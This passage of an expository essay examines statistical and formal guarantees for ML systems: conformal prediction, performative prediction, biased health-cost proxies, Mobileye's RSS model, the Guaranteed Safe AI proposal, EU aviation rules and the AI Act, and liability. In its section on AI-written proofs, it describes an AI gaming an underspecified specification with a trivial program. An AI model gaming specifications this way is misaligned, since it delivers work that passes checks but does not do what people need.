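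*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies the same problem for adaptive intervals. If each outcome arrives τ cases late, the paper's update rule splits into τ separate sequences. With a delay of 5, case 6 uses the result of case 1, case 7 uses the result of case 2, and so on. Each sequence can have 21 excess misses, so the total allowance is 21 × τ. The larger allowance hardly matters for the paper's examples, which are forecasts 5 to 40 minutes ahead. For the lender, a two-year delay means 20,000 sequences and an allowance of 420,000 excess misses. The allowance would fall to 5% of cases only after 840 years of applications.

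The lender could instead update a single setting whenever outcomes arrive. But *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that delays can then make the system overshoot, because it makes several predictions before the effect of an update is visible. El Halabi and Brandt argue that the important quantity is the ratio of the delay to the time that past errors remain informative. For example, two-year-old loan outcomes are useful if economic conditions last for a decade, but not if they change every few months. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, this ratio explained performance well for some kinds of data and poorly for others.

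### When decisions change the data

Some shifts happen because of the system's own decisions. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction. For example, if the lender charges higher interest to borrowers with higher predicted risk, the larger payments may cause some of them to default.

Suppose a group's default rate is 5% plus half of whatever rate the lender predicts. If the lender predicts 5%, then 7.5% default. If the lender retrains and predicts 7.5%, then 8.75% default. With more retraining, the prediction rises toward 10%, where it would match the actual rate. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitable measures of loss, repeated retraining settles in this way if people's response to the model is weak enough. If each extra point of predicted risk caused more than one extra point of defaults, the predictions would keep rising.

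At 10%, the lender's predictions are calibrated within groups and would pass any test of accuracy, even though its prices cause half of the defaults. An error rate can be misleading in the same way. One of the two lenders with a 2% error rate refuses the same 200 creditworthy cash earners every year. If those earners stop applying, its error rate falls to zero, although the model has not improved.

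Reweighting can handle some of these shifts. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses feedback covariate shift, in which the training data affect which inputs the system receives next. But reweighting by features cannot correct for the lender's interest rates, which change how often people with the same features default. Adaptive conformal inference and betting tests still work, apart from the delay, because they don't depend on why the data change, but they don't reveal the cause. To find out how many defaults its interest rates cause, the lender would have to vary them at random among similar borrowers.

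## Properties that are hard to define formally

A guarantee justifies trust in a system only if the proved property is the one people care about. A bound can be tight, apply to the program in use and still hold when the data change, yet limit something that hardly matters. A proof cannot show that the right property was chosen, because the property is defined before the proof begins. People have to check the choice in other ways, and this becomes harder as the aim moves from predicting a recorded outcome to avoiding blame or harm.

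### When the recorded outcome stands in for the real one

US health systems and insurers use algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that give them extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

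The programme was meant for the patients who most needed care, but insurance records don't measure need, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

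The algorithm did not use race as an input. Black and White patients with the same score had costs that differed by only 3 to 4%, so the algorithm nearly satisfied calibration within groups, one of the standard fairness definitions. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, because their care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses.

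In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose the developers had proved that predicted costs were within 5% of actual costs, on average, for both groups at every score. The proof could have been correct, and more data would have tightened the bound, but the guarantee would still have covered only cost. It might have done harm by reassuring the hospital that the algorithm was fair. The researchers found the problem because they could compare the scores with a different outcome, measured using diagnoses and laboratory tests.

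Among new models trained on the same data, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. Counting illnesses is a better measure of need than cost, but it is still imperfect because doctors can only record illnesses in people they see. Patients with poor access to care may therefore look healthier than they are.

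The lender's records have a similar gap. A borrower who repays by going without heating counts as a success.

### A formal definition of blame

Engineers can also try to define the property they care about directly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) did this for the driving-technology company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them steers into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead defines when a car is to blame for a collision. It formalises the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others.

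The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. The safe distance behind it is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared:

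1. During the response time, the rear car travels up to 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second.
2. It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 metres at the earliest.
4. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

When the gap falls to this distance, the rear car must respond in time and brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The distance is just long enough for both cars to stop without touching. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so, by induction, the rear car never hits the front one. If several cars are nearby, the car obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration.

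The full model also covers lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. Anyone who fails to respond as the rules require is responsible for the resulting collision, and if everyone follows the rules, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the rules for cars driving in line with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. It then translated the model into Python while preserving the proof.

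These proofs depend on the chosen limits. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that kept 56.5 metres away and braked only as hard as the rules require will hit it. Setting B to infinity would avoid this, but the model would then treat every car ahead as stationary. The safe distance would be 81.5 metres, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

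Blamelessness is also a weaker property than safety. If a pedestrian crosses against a red light when a car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. A fleet of cars could follow every rule and still have many collisions if other people often broke the rules, and only statistical evidence can show how many.

The proof also assumes that the positions and speeds of other road users are known, although the car has to get them from its sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours, which would take more than a billion hours of driving to test directly. They propose taking a majority vote among three sensing systems based on different technologies. Suppose each system has a probability of at most p per hour of missing a danger and at most p of reporting a false one. If the systems fail independently, the majority is wrong with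 probability at most 6p² per hour. For p = 1 in 100,000, that is 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target, so each system needs only hundreds of thousands of hours of testing.

The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently. If they do, two of them should fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but confirming this would take more driving than testing the whole car directly. The case for independence therefore rests on physics. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects affect radar but not cameras. This is plausible, but if joint failures were 1,000 times as common as independence implies, the limit would rise to 6 in 10 million, or 600 times the target.

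### Guaranteed Safe AI

Driving on a road involves a few measurable quantities, whereas a general-purpose AI system can affect the world in countless ways. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving the safety of such systems too. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
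- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

RSS has the same structure. Its limits on braking and acceleration are a simple world model, being blameless is the specification, and the inductive proof serves as the verifier. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each plan the system proposes.

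Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if the error probability is 0.1% per step, and 99.9% if it is one in a million.

Writing the specification may be even harder. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute may track harm well until a system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

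Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest starting with narrower properties, for example that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

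Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

One reader replied that this misrepresents Dalrymple and colleagues, who had proposed a synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, not a proof that any given DNA is harmless. The correction is fair, but the narrower property gives less protection, because a machine that provably can't make any listed sequence may still make a dangerous unlisted one.

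Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are good. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a system only has to predict that its plan will work, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful side effect using a model that people can audit.

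In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, argued in response to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety is provable. Another commenter agreed that this could protect a program against attack but asked how to specify that the program never damages anything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database server, and nobody can write a rule against a bug they don't know about. Omohundro then described the more limited goal of securing software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. That goal seems much more achievable, but meeting it would not establish that the AI itself is safe.

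Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting using AI to write verified software but not as a substitute for AI safety work. Max Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal, is more optimistic. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes turning a trained network into a Python program that adds numbers, then proving that the program is always correct. The example shows that researchers can sometimes replace a learned system with a provable one, but harm, unlike addition, has no agreed definition.

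The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas that the two sides can cite. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because general models were improving faster than expected. Its director, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million had moved to verification tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, is now focusing first on cybersecurity, where engineers already know how to state many of the properties they want.

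### Guarantees about what a language model writes

Another approach is to let a chosen judge decide which outputs are acceptable and prove a limit on how often the judge would object. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto published a method of this kind in 2024, based on conformal prediction. Suppose a company wants at least 90% of its chatbot's answers to contain no unsupported claims, and has 99 calibration questions:

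1. The chatbot answers each question, and a program splits the answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score.
2. A judge, which may be a person or another model, compares each claim with a reference text and marks it as supported or unsupported.
3. The company records the highest confidence given to any unsupported claim in each answer, or zero if there is none.
4. It sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
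5. In every new answer, it deletes the claims whose confidence is no higher than the threshold.

If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the shortened answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no claim that the judge would mark as unsupported. With a different score, similar methods can limit the average share of unsupported claims.

The guarantee does not cover the judge's mistakes. If the judge overlooks an unsupported claim in 5% of the shortened answers, up to 15% of them may contain one. The reference text may also be wrong, and an answer with every claim deleted passes automatically. Deleting claims can also make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot writes that a drug relieves pain and that people with kidney disease should not take it. If the warning receives a low confidence score, the method removes it and leaves a supported but misleading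 answer.

Automatic checkers have similar limits. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to save computation while training a language model. The model attempts each problem several times and learns from which attempts a checker accepts. Calibrated thresholds determine when it has made enough attempts, which reduced the number of attempts by 49 to 70% without lowering accuracy. For programming problems, the checker runs a set of hidden tests, so a program that passes them counts as correct even if it fails on other inputs. Zhu and colleagues' bounds on a language model's accuracy also depend on the program that verifies its answers.

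### Proofs written by AI

Proving that a program works for every input would avoid the limits of a finite set of tests, but such proofs used to take a lot of expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of that work, and during 2026 it became common for AI systems to write machine-checked proofs. A small program called the kernel checks these proofs, as it does proofs that a verifier writes out, so nobody has to trust the AI. ARIA points out that this also makes a proof harder to game than a set of tests.

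But the kernel checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because the company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI trained to produce accepted proofs could easily settle on such a program, because it is the easiest one to prove correct.

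AI can also translate ordinary language into formal statements, but a translation can be wrong and still be provable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accepting a translated mathematical statement if the AI can prove it and it helps prove other results, as the original did. This is sensible for mathematics, where each result connects to many others, but a company's safety requirement usually lacks the connections that would expose a mistranslation.

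AI-written proofs help most when people already agree on a specification, the condition the Harvard group set for guarantees in 2017. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from the language C into Rust. The old program serves as the specification, and the proof shows that the new one behaves the same way, which includes reproducing any mistakes in the old one's results.

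If proofs were easy to produce, the lender could prove fifty properties of its model instead of one, but somebody would still have to decide whether those were the right fifty. Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to audit carefully. AI can help with the audit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. For the hospital, a list of patients ranked differently by "high future cost" and "many active illnesses" would have included very sick people who had received little care. A doctor might have recognised the problem at once. But somebody would first have had to propose illness as an alternative to cost, and the hospital would have needed records of patients' illnesses.

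## What regulators and the law ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment, and it is one of the few regulators to have asked for bounds on how a model will perform on new data. In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which lists objectives for companies that want approval for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The objectives are not law, but they tell companies early what the agency is likely to expect. Two of them concern bounds:

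- LM-04: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."
- LM-14: the applicant should then "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds" on the test data.

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's errors in development and its errors in operation. EASA gives the example of the VC bound, under which a model family with a VC dimension of 100,000 needs about 12 billion training cases to keep the gap within 1 percentage point. The agency accepts that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it suggests using bounds calculated from a large test set instead.

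The objectives set no maximum for the bound, so even a bound of 100% would count as quantifiable, although it would be useless in the safety assessment that must follow. If the bound comes from testing, an applicant can state the size of the gap before training, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 fresh cases whatever the model. Verifying that bound on the same test set only repeats the calculation, so LM-14 is a real check only for a bound that comes from the training data.

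In the paper, EASA also calls formal methods promising for showing that a system is robust in adverse conditions, but finds that they still seem limited to local evaluations, which cover only the inputs close to a given one. EASA will not yet accept systems that keep learning in operation. That would probably rule out adaptive conformal inference in a safety-related system, because the method changes its threshold after every outcome.

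### Which bounds aviation can use

EASA's view of loose bounds comes from a study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. The study ended in 2020 and used a system that guides landings from camera images. A second study covered the detection of other aircraft. In its report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) add two conditions. The guarantee must still hold when the system is moved from the developers' computers to the hardware on the aircraft, and the inputs in operation must fit the distribution that the developers identified. They also warn that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on one test set. The lender's guarantee was most likely to fail at these points, so the aviation work is more realistic than much of the theory.

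EASA then managed a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024. They tried several bounds on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions. The bounds on the generalisation gap were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights were misleading, because networks that scored better on them generalised worse.

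Galibert and colleagues conclude that bounds need support from other evidence, such as statistical tests, simulation and conformal prediction, partly because every bound assumes something about the quality of the data. They also ask how the errors of a 95% accurate model are distributed.

Collision avoidance systems can get around the problem because the correct advice already exists in a large table, which the network only compresses. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with simplified versions of the system whose networks Katz and colleagues verified. They ran their networks on every entry in the table. The networks gave the right advice for 99.65% of the about 2 million entries for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% of the about 36 million for vertical ones. A second, smaller table stores the entries the networks got wrong, and the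 system checks it first. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table on every entry, and the generalisation gap is zero.

This is a stronger result than any statistical bound, but it holds only at the points in the table. The system treats a situation between two points as if it were at the nearest point. The simplified horizontal version also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would have roughly 10,000 times as many entries. The lender cannot use the method because nobody has a table of the right decision for every possible applicant.

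### European aviation proposals since 2024

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal introduces technology-neutral requirements on matters such as transparency and human oversight, rather than adapting existing regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

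EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. Christensen and colleagues report that it also splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a bound given before training and one for a bound checked after training. In their view, bounds from learning theory are still too loose to meet the first objective for large networks, while an exhaustive check meets the second. The split makes sense because it separates a prediction about a training method from a measurement of a finished model.

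In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 but no second proposal. One question the paper recommends to regulators, but does not answer, is "Who remains responsible for the decision or action in the case of advanced automation?"

### Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act

Aviation rules only have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but the Act applies directly to lenders in the EU. It lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it, and a lender that builds its own model is both.

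Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life but sets no numerical threshold. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured, and Article 13 requires the instructions to mention foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The Act does not require proofs, but a provider with a proved error limit could meet both duties by publishing the limit together with its assumptions. Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to make a model fail, and a robustness certificate would be relevant evidence there.

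The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these requirements to lenders from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended timetable therefore determines whether an authority could already fine the lender in December 2026.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that neither Article 15 nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies what form the evidence must take, and that the Act sets no acceptable failure rate. They propose that a public authority first decide what failure rate is acceptable and for which range of inputs. A statistical tool that needs no access to the system's weights would then test whether the system stays within that rate.

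Separating the two decisions is a good idea, because no engineer can derive an acceptable failure rate from the data. The proposed test is less convincing. Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system with a target of one failure in a billion operating hours, and they suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. If each test counted as an hour, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests. Even the exact binomial bound would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Their tool needs far fewer because it assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, but a sample of ordinary size can't confirm that assumption for events so rare. They also rely on other rules to cover fairness, explanation and inputs outside the certified range.

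### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision relies on a high-risk system and significantly affects them. The deployer must describe the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An error rate is not an element of any one decision, so the lender could not answer a refused applicant by citing its 5% limit.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, and for loans it often does. In a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that data-protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different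 data would have changed the result might be. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to have a person review an automated credit assessment.

Formal methods could help provide the kind of explanation the court described. A verifier can search for a change that would reverse a refusal and may find, for example, that the model would have approved the applicant with €2,000 more income. If it also proves that no smaller increase would have been enough, the applicant gets a reason that is certain to be true of the model.

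### Standards for neural-network robustness

The AI Act leaves most technical detail to European standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in 2025, and the Commission cited the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described AS6983, the aviation industry's planned standard for machine learning, as forthcoming.

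ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. The lender could follow it to prove that an error of up to 2% in the stated income would not reverse a particular decision. The standard sets no pass mark, so it would not specify whether 2% is enough or for what share of applicants the proof should succeed. Following an international standard also does not by itself create the presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

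### Whether a bound answers a discrimination claim

The lender refuses the same 200 creditworthy cash earners every year, and 150 of them are women. Suppose it has proved, with a failure probability of 5%, that its refusal rates for creditworthy men and women differ by at most 5 percentage points. It has 4,800 creditworthy applicants of each sex, so it wrongly refuses 3.1% of the women and 1.0% of the men. The gap is well within the proved limit, but creditworthy women are three times as likely to be refused as creditworthy men.

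A 2004 EU directive requires equal treatment of men and women in access to services, including loans. It prohibits a neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If a woman shows facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that there was none.

The bound would help the lender argue that the disadvantage is small, but the directive sets no threshold and doesn't specify whether to compare rates by subtracting or dividing. In an employment case, *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for bringing unfair dismissal claims. The Court of Justice did not think this gap was obviously large enough, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. A model with frozen weights that refuses the same people each year produces that kind of persistent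 gap.

The woman could also challenge the model's specific rule of treating irregular deposits as a bad sign, and the lender would then have to justify that rule. Avoiding defaults is a legitimate aim, but refusing these 200 people prevents no defaults, since all of them would have repaid. A bound on the gap does not help with this part of the case. The lender would need evidence that irregular deposits predict default among its applicants as a whole, and that it could not have avoided the harm by using a less damaging model.

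Closing the gap can also create a legal risk. Giving men and women different cut-offs can equalise error rates, but it treats individuals differently because of their sex. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers vary premiums by sex where accurate statistics supported it. Accurate statistics about a group are therefore a weak defence for treating its members differently, even if the statistics are proved. If the cash earners were half men and half women, they would have no claim under this directive, because being paid in cash is not a protected characteristic.

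### Mathematical and legal guarantees

In law, a guarantee is a promise with a remedy, so whoever makes it has to repair, replace or pay if it turns out to be false. Lenders rely on such a promise when a guarantor agrees to repay a loan if the borrower does not. If the assumptions of a mathematical guarantee fail, the theorem is still true and does not oblige anyone to provide a remedy.

The aviation documents distinguish technical guarantees from legal commitments. EASA's Concept Paper includes an objective on generalisation bounds, but EASA states that the paper is no "warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". The MLEAP report, which studied how to guarantee generalisation, begins by ruling out any legally binding commitment by the agency.

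A contract can turn a theorem into a legal guarantee. A company that sells the lender a model could promise that the error rate among randomly approved applicants will stay below 5% each year, and pay a fixed sum for every percentage point above that. The proof would help the seller set a price, because it limits the chance of exceeding 5% to 1% as long as its assumptions hold. The seller would bear the risk that the assumptions fail. If the contract excludes changes in the applicant population, the lender bears the risk of those changes instead, so buyers of a "guaranteed" model should check for this exclusion before they read the proof.

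### If the applicants change

Suppose the lender bought its model, and an independent auditor certified on 1 March that the error rate was below 5%. In September the lender opens a branch near a university. Two thousand students apply in the next year, and the model is wrong about 800 of these students because it was trained on data from few people without a credit history. It also makes 300 mistakes among the usual 10,000 applicants, so its overall error rate rises to about 9%.

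The auditor is probably not liable. Its certificate covered the population it sampled and is still correct for that population. The auditor could be liable if it was careless, for example if its test cases were not independent or if it wrote "error rate below 5%" without naming the population. Levy and Perl's scheme would also have required a new certificate when the applicants changed. Levy and Perl leave liability for other work.

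As the provider, the seller would have to describe the foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy and keep monitoring the system after the sale. If it never disclosed that the training data contained few people under 25, it may have broken the first duty. If it did disclose this, the lender bears more of the responsibility.

The lender has the weakest defence. A deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure the data are representative for the system's purpose. The lender chose to open the branch, so it knew about the change on the first day without needing a statistical test. A recession would be a harder case, because the lender would not have caused it and final outcomes take two years. The dispute would then be about whether a careful lender would have reacted to early missed payments.

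Even a student who can show that the lender was at fault may receive very little:

| EU law | What a wrongly refused student could get |
|---|---|
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | An explanation and a review by a person |
| Data-protection law | Correction of false data, and compensation for harm from a breach of that law |
| AI Act | An explanation and a right to complain to an authority; any fine goes to the state |
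| Equality directives on services | Compensation for discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, but not by age |
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Nothing for a refused loan |

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. The European Commission also proposed a directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. No EU law gives a creditworthy person a general right to a loan, so a refusal that is merely mistaken often has no remedy beyond a review of the decision, though national law may offer more.

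Passengers on international flights covered by the Montreal Convention are better protected, because the airline must compensate them for injuries from an accident on board, up to a fixed sum, without proof of fault. If a certified collision-avoidance system failed because traffic had changed, injured passengers would not have to find out which assumption of the proof was false. The airline would pay them and could then take up that question with the manufacturer.
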